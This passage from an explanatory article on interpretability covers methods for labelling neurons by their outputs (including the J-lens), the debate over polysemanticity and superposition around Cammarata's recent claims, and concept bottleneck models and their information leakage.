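where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. A language model then receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description. The other method, TokenChange, intervenes in the model. It runs 32 random passages, fixes the unit at a high activation, and finds the tokens whose scores change most on average. Both are far cheaper than searching a large body of text for passages that activate the unit.

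Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary input-centric ones on several thousand units from four models. The units included 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the rest came from sparse autoencoders. Every label faced two tests:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first group produced a higher average activation.
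- For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random units. A second language model read the label and had to pick the matching set of texts, which it would manage a third of the time by guessing.

Input-centric labels generally did better on the input test and output-centric labels on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. This was true even of the carefully selected descriptions from Choi and colleagues, which did best on the input test. Apart from those descriptions, labels that combined all three kinds of evidence did best on both tests.

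The output scores for units in MLP layers reached only 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for units in the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the stream only gradually, which makes its units harder to use for steering. The test may also lower the scores because it holds a unit at a high activation on every token. A neuron that promotes "war" after "trade" would normally fire on only a few tokens, so a correct description of its usual effect might not match the text generated during the test.

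The researchers also compared input and output labels by hand for 100 autoencoder units whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the units. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear connection. The percentages may differ for ordinary neurons, but the comparison shows that an input label can be accurate and still leave out much of what a unit does.

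An output label can also help find inputs that activate a unit. Some autoencoder units had never fired on the text researchers had tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-centric descriptions and tokens of 1,850 such units to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the units in the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers. Most successes came from a prompt with just one ordinary token, so trying the tokens a unit promotes was often enough.

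These methods can't easily describe a unit that tracks something we have no ordinary word for, such as a token's position in a sentence. VocabProj is also less accurate in early layers, because it doesn't account for what later layers do to the vector.

### Reading a neuron's output with the J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic to find which words a model is disposed to produce when its residual stream contains a given vector. It works as follows:

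1. Run a prompt through the model and calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final vector, at the same token and at every later one. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply the vector of interest by J, rescale it, and use the model's own output matrix to turn the result into a score for every token.
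4. Rank the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

Suppose adding a small amount of a neuron's output vector raises the score of "John" by 0.1 in one prompt, 0.3 in a second and 0.5 in a third. Leaving aside the rescaling, the J-lens gives "John" the average, 0.3, and ranks it against every other token. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to promote "John" from effects specific to one prompt.

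Because the J-lens looks up single tokens, it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. Gurnee and colleagues also found its lists noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) trace some of the noise to token positions whose unreliable sensitivities distort the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give it. This weighting mostly discards the bad groups. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens.

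In a November 2026 project from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap used the original J-lens to reconsider why researchers had given up on neurons. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John", although its input-centric description never mentions the name. Its inputs, about a password cracker and a Gospel author, seem unrelated, but it promotes "John" in both cases.

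The neuron, in layer 28, also shows why the sign of an activation matters. Its gate, which controls whether a signal gets through, is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. Anyone who looked up the unreversed vector would find "John" near the bottom of the list instead of the top.

The label "John" is still incomplete. It predicts which word the neuron promotes, but not when, and the two uses have a name in common but not a meaning. In their companion piece, Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines whether and how strongly the neuron adds a fixed vector. To predict the neuron's behaviour, a person would need to know both the contexts and the vector.

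Shone and Dunlap went beyond individual examples by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the many observations of neurons that fire on unrelated inputs. The John neuron, for example, fires on unrelated inputs but doesn't add both "John" and, say, "Thursday" at once. The low figure depends on recognising what a neuron contributes, and a search that relies on the J-lens could miss a second concept that no single token expresses.

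They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Otherwise, a vector that promoted "John" in layer 10 could promote something else in layer 20, and a researcher might need a different dictionary for every layer. This is slightly surprising, because Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to correct for changes in how layers represent things. Both can be true if the changes are gradual through most of the model and larger near its ends. That would fit Gurnee and colleagues' finding that readable concepts appear only after the first layers, and that the next word replaces them in the last few.

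In their final result, Shone and Dunlap found that it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread out but still readable. The strength of this evidence depends on how strictly one judges "related", since a fact about a Gospel is loosely connected to a great many words. The finding also limits what one can predict from a single label. A neuron with a correct output label may contribute to the model's answer about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but switching off that neuron alone should usually leave the answer unchanged.

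## Neurons that respond to several things

Some neurons fire on several things that people see as unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and for years their existence was the main argument against labelling neurons. If a neuron fires on both cats and cars, neither label fits, and nobody can tell from its activation which one is in the picture. The usual explanation was that networks learn more things than they have neurons, so training packs unrelated things into the same neuron. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had popularised the best-known example rejected that explanation of it.

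### The cat and car neuron

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that 4e:55, neuron 55 in layer 4e of the 2014 image network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether these share some feature and concluded that they don't, because the images that feature visualisation produced for the neuron contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

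Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. A strong positive weight from a "wheel" neuron to a "car" neuron is easy to understand. But if both neurons have five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings, and nobody can examine each pair separately.

Olah and colleagues thought they had seen how such a neuron forms. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. This neuron feeds into several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, not into another car detector as the researchers had expected. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing couldn't be a simple failure to tell them apart. They suggested that mixing saves neurons, because later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. They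 called this arrangement superposition.

### Three features in two neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues turned this suggestion into a mathematical model. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

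Their toy network receives a list of feature values, **x**, squeezes it into a shorter list, **h**, and tries to recover the original:

**h** = W**x**

**x**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**) = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + **b**)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and training adjusts W and the constants **b** to make **x**′ as close to **x** as possible. The entries of **h** serve as the neurons, although the network applies no nonlinear function to them until it reconstructs the features.

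Suppose there are three features and only two neurons. The directions can point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's value is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5. With **b** set to zero, the recovered value of the first feature is therefore

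x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

and the other two follow the same pattern. The table shows what comes back when each feature is either present (1) or absent (0).

| Features present | Before the ReLU | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The first only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reconstructs a single active feature perfectly, because the interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two features are active at once, the network outputs each at half strength, and when all three are active, it outputs zero for each.

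Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is present independently with probability p. A network without superposition can give each of two features its own neuron and always output the average for the third, which leaves an expected squared error of p(1 − p). With the triangle, the squared error is 0.5 when exactly two features are present, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), and 3 when all three are present, which has probability p³. The expected error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

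| How often each feature occurs | Error without superposition | Error with the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

The triangle is worse for common features and far better for rare ones. Most things a network might need to recognise, such as a particular person or a breed of dog, are absent from nearly every input.

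The trained networks in the study behaved in much the same way. When features were common, a network with five features and two neurons kept the two most important features and ignored the rest, but when features were rare, it arranged all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition. Larger layers have far more room because, although a space with n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

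Elhage and colleagues' experiments show that superposition can happen and when it is useful, but not that 4e:55 is an example of it. They write that it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Their features were artificial, and in most of the experiments they occurred independently of one another.

The hypothesis is discouraging for anyone who wants to label neurons. In the triangle, swapping the features around would leave the error unchanged. Features would then share a neuron more or less by accident of training, and studying the combination would reveal nothing. Cammarata compares such a network to a knot that researchers would have to unfold before they could study it.

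### Unfolding the knot

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites one layer's activations as a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. If **a** is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates

**f** = ReLU(E**a** + **c**)

**a**′ = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

where each **d** is a direction in the dictionary and each f is the strength of that entry. Training adjusts everything to minimise

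‖**a** − **a**′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations, and the second penalises the use of many entries at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. In the triangle example, the second feature produces activations of −0.5 and 0.87. Given these, a successful autoencoder with three dictionary entries would activate only the entry for the second feature. Researchers then label the dictionary entries instead of the neurons.

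*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The transformer's neurons were less interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

InceptionV1's early layers contain neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle, but some angles seem to have no detector. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes autoencoder features that detect curves at some of these missing angles, and others that split polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. So even where single neurons are fairly easy to interpret, some useful features are combinations of neurons.

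The method has limitations. The copy is imperfect, someone has to choose the size of the dictionary, and autoencoders can produce readable entries even for networks with random weights. Autoencoders also rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction and that the length of the vector shows how strongly the concept is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steered towards different tasks when used separately but towards an unrelated task when added together.

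Hewitt made these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that ordinary directions do. But the problem could also affect neurons, because a neuron adds a longer or shorter copy of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the length alone could change what the copy does.

### Several meanings without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is only one possible cause of it. A neuron can respond to several things even if the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

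The features may simply point in other directions than the neurons. Suppose a network has two features, A and B, and two neurons with the activations

n₁ = (A + B)/√2 and n₂ = (A − B)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features, and rotating the activations by 45 degrees separates the features completely. Something similar may happen in AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the mixtures of neurons along which activations vary most. Explanations that used the components were more complete and easier to understand. There are never more principal components than neurons, so this advantage doesn't come from storing extra features. The result is also compatible with the earlier finding that AlexNet's neurons match more concepts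 than randomly rotated ones do, since a well-chosen mixture can be easier to interpret than a neuron even if a random mixture isn't.

A neuron may also compute an intermediate step. One way to multiply two numbers is

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A network that uses this method needs neurons that respond to the sum x + y, but someone who tested them by changing x and y separately would find that they respond to two unrelated things.

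A neuron that seems to respond to several things may instead respond to one thing that people haven't thought of. Some InceptionV1 neurons confused Olah and colleagues at first, but turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that helps to detect the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Until somebody noticed this, the photographs that activated such a neuron would have seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron is of this kind.

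### The case that networks were clean all along

In Cammarata's new account, 4e:55 detects a shape, which DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes as a sharp V that opens outwards. Cat faces, car fronts, fox faces, rising flames and jets of water all contain this shape and activate the neuron. Round, soft shapes suppress it.

Cammarata thinks the earlier researchers missed this because their tools were poor. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that feature visualisation takes shortcuts to reach the highest possible activation. InceptionV1 learned from a collection with many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appear in the images even when the neuron is not detecting them. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure to keep activations closer to those that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppresses each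 neuron.

Independent work by Geirhos and colleagues supports this complaint. They found that visualisations and matching photographs activate most of Inception-V1's layers quite differently. Still, feature visualisation only adds things that raise the neuron's activation. If whiskers raise it, even a little, then "V shape" is an incomplete description of what the neuron responds to.

Cammarata has also reinterpreted the circuit that seemed to hide cars among dog neurons. As 高 describes it, the team traced the signals, switched off parts of the circuit, and concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to any symmetrical object that faces the viewer. They looked like dog detectors because most such objects in the training photographs were dogs. After these neurons detect that a car is facing forwards, the signal continues to the parts of the network that recognise cars. Superposition would require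 later neurons to decode "car" from the combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata reports that none do. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit that shows the same thing.

The essay replaces superposition with what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first responds to one thing, then to related things, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives the example of a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers that could spread to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers and finally to broccoli. Anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the neuron responded to a random mixture of things.

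The two explanations predict different results when a network has too few neurons. Superposition should make single neurons respond to unrelated things, while recursive generalisation should produce neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds. Cammarata tested this by cutting one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. According to DeepTech深科技, neurons for continuous curves and closed loops in general replaced neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

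This is good evidence for broader categories, partly because the experiment changes the supposed cause of superposition. But it may not be a hard test of superposition, because curves appear in nearly every photograph and, in the toy model, superposition helps only with rare features. Repeating the experiment on a layer that recognises rare objects would better distinguish the two theories.

Cammarata acknowledges that the last layers of the original InceptionV1 are hard to read. They are still messy after retraining, which the essay attributes to an outdated design that makes neurons in late layers overgrow. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret in a network with a modernized design, the same training data and about the same size. DeepTech深科技 identifies this network as a ConvNeXt, whose layers, like a transformer's, add to a running total. Cammarata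 trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found all of them broadly readable.

These percentages depend on what Cammarata's team considered easy to interpret. The comparison between the designs is more convincing than either figure alone, because the size and data stayed the same. It suggests that some polysemanticity comes from the architecture, and that designers can reduce it without meaning to.

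For language models, the essay relies on preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, which has more than a trillion parameters.

Other research supports the claim that neurons don't combine things arbitrarily. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, found that language models with different architectures and training share many of the same odd combinations. If these combinations were accidents of training, each model should have its own. This is evidence against purely random packing, but not against superposition in general. Gong and colleagues still call it superposition, and describe the associations behind it as stable but not fully intelligible. Elhage and colleagues had also found that features are arranged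 less arbitrarily when some of them tend to occur together.

### Modes and description tests

In the essay's technical companion, Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron does in the network rather than what its inputs have in common. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. They traced which earlier parts of the model caused a neuron to fire and which later parts used its output, and called this set of connections a subcircuit. They grouped similar subcircuits into "modes". For example, a neuron that mostly deals with Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

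Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The rest had a few modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", a more modest conclusion than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

Modes improve on looking for a common theme, because two passages can seem unrelated to a reader even if the same earlier neurons drive the response to both and the same later neurons use it. But someone still has to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode. Depending on how strict that standard is, the same neuron could have anywhere from one mode to hundreds.

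A comparison with random directions can show whether the standard is too loose. Random mixtures of neurons should have no single function, so if the method also found only one or two modes in each of them, it would be finding order that isn't there. The strength of the result depends on how much the neurons differ from these random mixtures. Tigges and colleagues include such baselines, but the paper's abstract gives no figure for them.

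Much of the dispute is about how to describe similar results. The *NeuronScope* method also splits a neuron's activations into groups by meaning and describes each group. These descriptions match the activations better than a single description does, much as one would expect if neurons had a few distinct modes. NeuronScope's creators present this as evidence of "hidden polysemanticity", while Tigges and colleagues present a similar picture as evidence that neurons are readable.

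Tigges and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions predict what neurons do. Accuracy was 95% in the fairly easy comparison with random text. In a harder test, a model used a neuron's description to simulate that neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off and put the simulated activations in its place, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

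The score is a share of what the best possible simulation could recover. Suppose switching off a neuron raises the model's loss by 10 units, and the best possible simulation could bring it down by 8. A score of 73% then means a reduction of about 5.8 units, or 58% of the increase. The simulation also covers only the strong activations, where descriptions work best. The test is still demanding, because the simulation must produce the right strength at the right token, and the score measures the effect on the model, not just how closely simulated and real activations agree.

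DeepTech深科技 reports a further test, from Cammarata's essay, on 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used each neuron's description to write passages that should activate it and similar passages that shouldn't. Among the descriptions that could be tested, 76% of the passages meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar ones. This result is more informative than the 95%, since a vague description would have failed on the similar passages. The test doesn't measure how often the neurons fire on things that their descriptions leave out.

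Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features, which is further evidence that neurons are reasonable units to study. The result removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders, but a circuit can be small even if some of its neurons have no clear meaning.

### Where superposition could remain

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a model with spare capacity.

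Overlap is harder to avoid in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which all add their output to a stream with 4,096 coordinates. That is 112 neurons per coordinate. At most 4,096 vectors can be at right angles to one another in that space, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap, even if each neuron responds to only one thing.

Linsefors gives three other reasons. One is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 other features are present at a strength of 1, their combined interference with any one feature is typically about √100 × 0.016, or 0.16. With 1,000 features it is about 0.5, half the strength of a real signal. A model might still work with this much noise in the residual stream if its neurons can filter it out, but not if the neurons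 add more.

Extra circuitry could correct such errors, but Linsefors thinks it would probably use more resources than it saved. The remaining reason comes from a method that splits a model's weights into simple components that each implement a small part of what the model has learned. The method found fewer active components in the MLPs than neurons, whereas one would expect more if neurons were packed with unrelated features. This is suggestive, but a method that overlooked rarely used components would also give a low count.

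The toy models fit this view surprisingly well. In the triangle example, no nonlinear function acts on the two stored values, so they resemble coordinates of the residual stream more than MLP neurons. Showing that neurons can calculate with features in superposition is harder. Elhage and colleagues built a toy network that calculates the absolute values of such features. Another toy network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its success to a noisy residual stream that mixes the inputs.

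If Linsefors is right, Cammarata can be right about neurons even though superposition is real. But labelling the neurons would not make the connections between them easy to read. Turner and colleagues point out that one unit can affect another only through the crowded residual stream. Two units that are never active together can therefore have a strong connection in the weights that does nothing useful, and someone reading them would mistake it for part of how the model works.

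### Weak activations

Cammarata's figure of 90% applies mainly to strong activations. One neuron in the essay fires strongly on the Titanic, and more weakly on other sea voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. Whether such a neuron responds to one thing or several depends on how weak an activation is counted as a response.

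Researchers often set the limit by percentile, which can make a neuron that responds to one thing look as if it responds to several. Suppose a neuron fires clearly on only 500 of a million tokens. The top 1% contains 10,000 tokens, so the neuron is hardly active in 95% of these examples, which may have nothing in common. A limit of half the neuron's highest activation would avoid this problem. Cammarata therefore opposes a single standard for all neurons and prefers a limit that suits each one's natural range. That is sensible, but it leaves the limit to the judgement of someone who hopes to find a neuron that responds to one thing.

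A better approach is to look at how much the weaker activations matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that is generally true of language models, a label for strong activations covers most of what a neuron does. It isn't true of ResNet-50, where most of an average neuron's effect came from its weaker activations. A label could therefore miss most of a neuron's effect even if the neuron's strongest activations have a clear meaning.

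A tool can also count too many functions for a neuron. One tool assigned the Titanic neuron several unrelated functions, but in many of these cases the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

### What counts as one concept

Even with a fixed limit, the number of jobs a neuron is said to have depends on the words available to describe them. InceptionV1 has a neuron that fires on dogs' heads facing left or right, which earlier layers detect separately. Olah and colleagues didn't call it polysemantic, because "dog head" covers both cases. They called another neuron, 4e:55, polysemantic because they had no phrase that covered all its cases. When Cammarata proposed "V shape", 4e:55 no longer counted as polysemantic, although the neuron itself hadn't changed.

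Someone labelling a neuron can easily find a phrase that covers almost any set of things. A Dalmatian and a newspaper are both black and white. A cat can be linked to the front of a car through "jaguar", which is both an animal and a car company. A labeller who can use abstract shapes, associations and chains of associations will rarely fail to find a link, and a language model can keep suggesting more. When Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of ten random sentences, the annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets. A common thread is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a single function, unless it also predicts something new.

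For 4e:55, the two descriptions imply different responses to some easily found inputs. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should fire on two plain lines that meet at a point, and much less on a flat-faced Persian cat or the rounded front of an old Volkswagen Beetle. If it detects cats and cars, it should fire on the cat and the Beetle, and much less on the lines. Olah and colleagues had already used artificial drawings and rotated photographs to check their curve detectors, so the method is well established.

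A neuron's training history provides another check. If "do it yourself" grew out of "diy", then copies of the model saved at different stages of training should show the responses appearing in that order, each close to an earlier one. Superposition gives no reason to expect this order. Cammarata says that the pattern has held in every neuron observed during training. The test would be stronger if people predicted the next response before looking at the later copies, since almost any sequence can seem natural afterwards.

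Estimates like the 90% also need a control group of fake neurons. Researchers could make each one by mixing the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons, then give it to the same describer without saying that the examples are mixed. The 90% would be much more convincing if the describer nearly always found two jobs, but would mean very little if it found one main job for most of the mixtures.

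In the tests on 200 neurons, the descriptions correctly excluded most near misses, which shows that they are informative. But the tests don't show that each neuron responds to only one thing. "Fires on Colorado, and occasionally on tornadoes" could predict a neuron's activity very well while naming two things. For someone who wants to use the network, the description's accuracy matters more than how many things it names. An accurate three-line description is better than a single wrong word, though three lines for each of several hundred thousand neurons would be far too much to read.

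An explanation that makes sense afterwards may be of little help in predicting what a neuron will respond to. People can understand why a neuron for "iy" also fires on "do it yourself" once it has been explained, but hardly anyone who knew only that it detects "iy" would have predicted this. Unless the label includes such additional responses, users have to accept being wrong about them.

Looking at a neuron's output also doesn't fully show whether it has one function or several. Shone and Dunlap rarely found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at the same time, but their "John" neuron promotes the same name for a password cracker and for an Apostle. Whether this counts as one function or two depends on whether the function is to produce the name "John" or to identify which "John" is meant.

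Independent researchers have begun to check Cammarata's estimate, and inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study of the 90% claim. The study's result will depend heavily on whether raters may use descriptions like "V shape", so the researchers would need to decide this before anyone looks at a neuron.

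## Networks trained so that units have names

If a network's builders decide in advance what each unit should mean, nobody needs to argue about whether "V shape" is one concept. The builders can name units before training and penalise the network when a unit's activity doesn't match its name. Another approach is to restrict the connections between neurons, in the hope that the neurons will be easier to name after training.

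### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns an image **x** into a short list of concept values, and the second part, f, turns those values into the answer:

**ĉ** = g(**x**) and ŷ = f(**ĉ**)

The list is called a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the image. Building and using such a network takes five steps:

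1. Collect images for which people have recorded both the right answer and the value of each concept.
2. Resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron per concept.
3. Train the neurons to match the recorded values, and train f to give the right answer.
4. Run a new image through the network and read the concept values from the layer.
5. If a value looks wrong, replace it and run f again.

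One of their networks graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts. Here is a simplified version with two concepts and invented weights:

grade = 0.2 + 0.8 × narrowing of the joint + 0.6 × bone spurs

Suppose the network gives narrowing a value of 2 and bone spurs a value of 1. The grade is 0.2 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.4. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is only a flaw in the image and changes its value to 0, the grade drops to 1.8. The radiologist now knows how much the spur added to the grade. But removing a real spur wouldn't necessarily improve a patient's arthritis, because the network may use a concept that merely accompanies the disease.

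The second task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The table compares an ordinary network with bottleneck networks trained in three different ways.

| Network | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint: both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential: g first, then f on g's predicted values | 0.418 | 24.3% |
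| Independent: f trained on the true values | 0.435 | 24.0% |

So the bottleneck made predictions less accurate on birds but not on X-rays. The bottlenecks also got only about 3% of the bird attribute values wrong, compared with 9.3% when Koh and colleagues estimated them from weighted sums of the ordinary network's neurons after training.

Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the recorded data, not from people using the network, so the result shows how much a user could gain by always being right about the concepts. But in one network, which Koh and colleagues had trained jointly with very little weight on the concepts, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

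### When a named unit carries something else

A likely reason is that a unit can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a unit called "red wings" outputs 0.95 for northern cardinals and 0.85 for summer tanagers. Anyone reading the layer would correctly conclude that both birds have red wings. But f can also use the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 to distinguish the species, even if that difference comes from g detecting the cardinal's crest. If a user "corrects" both values to 1, f loses that information.

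In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested whether units carry information beyond their named concepts by training X-ray networks with only one concept each. For one of the ten concepts, predicting the arthritis grade from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80. A jointly trained network with a single unit for that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten. The other nine concepts showed the same pattern. Because the units predicted arthritis much better than the concepts themselves did, they must have carried other information.

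Joint training rewards leakage, since any extra information that improves the answer reduces the penalty. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when g was trained separately from the task. They took a collection of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no 4s or 5s. They trained one unit to detect 4s and another to detect 5s, so the right output was always "no". Then they trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two outputs. The true concept values are the same for every digit, so the network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

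The units output probabilities, which are lower for some non-matching digits than for others. A 9, for example, may get a higher probability of being a 4 than a 0 does, because it looks more like one. These small differences show roughly how similar an image is to the others, which is enough to make a fair guess about whether the digit is odd.

An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the network had units for only the first two. Knowing the signs of two numbers determines the answer only half the time, so a network limited to those signs can't get an AUC above 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third number.

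*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the unit's output, Y the answer, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the digit experiment, the right-hand side is zero.

### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is to train f on the true concept values, so it never learns to use the extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest this may be the only one of the three training methods that works as intended. On birds, this method raised the error rate from 19.9% to 24.0%.

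Another remedy is to round each unit's output to yes or no. This removes the degrees of confidence, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some leakage remains. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no answers to meaningless, randomly chosen questions can together reveal a lot about an image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead proposes penalising a unit during training for carrying information beyond its concept.

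One could also add unnamed units to represent whatever the list leaves out. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this with the three numbers, the unnamed unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and the named units still carried information about one another.

A bottleneck network can have a low leakage score even though its named units don't explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four bottleneck designs, and one scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The names of its units may still be accurate.

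Preventing leakage can also make a network much less accurate when the listed concepts don't contain enough information for the task. The size of that loss shows how much of the network's performance the named concepts can't explain.

### Language models with named units

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). To classify documents, they had ChatGPT write between 208 and 476 concepts for each dataset, such as "overpriced" for customer reviews. A separate model scored how closely each text matched each concept, and the researchers trained one unit per concept to follow these scores. On four datasets, the resulting classifiers were either slightly more accurate than ordinary ones or at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate.

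However, part of this accuracy comes from a questionable step that builds the right answer into the concept scores. ChatGPT wrote the concepts separately for each class, and before training, the researchers set a concept's score to zero for every text from a different class. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, a positive review that complains about the price counts as not overpriced. The "overpriced" unit may therefore learn something closer to "negative review that mentions the price". This step raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%.

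One of their own tests is consistent with this. When they switched off the "overpriced" unit, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A second language model found a clear complaint about overpricing in 79% of them. It found none in the other 564, although it may have missed some.

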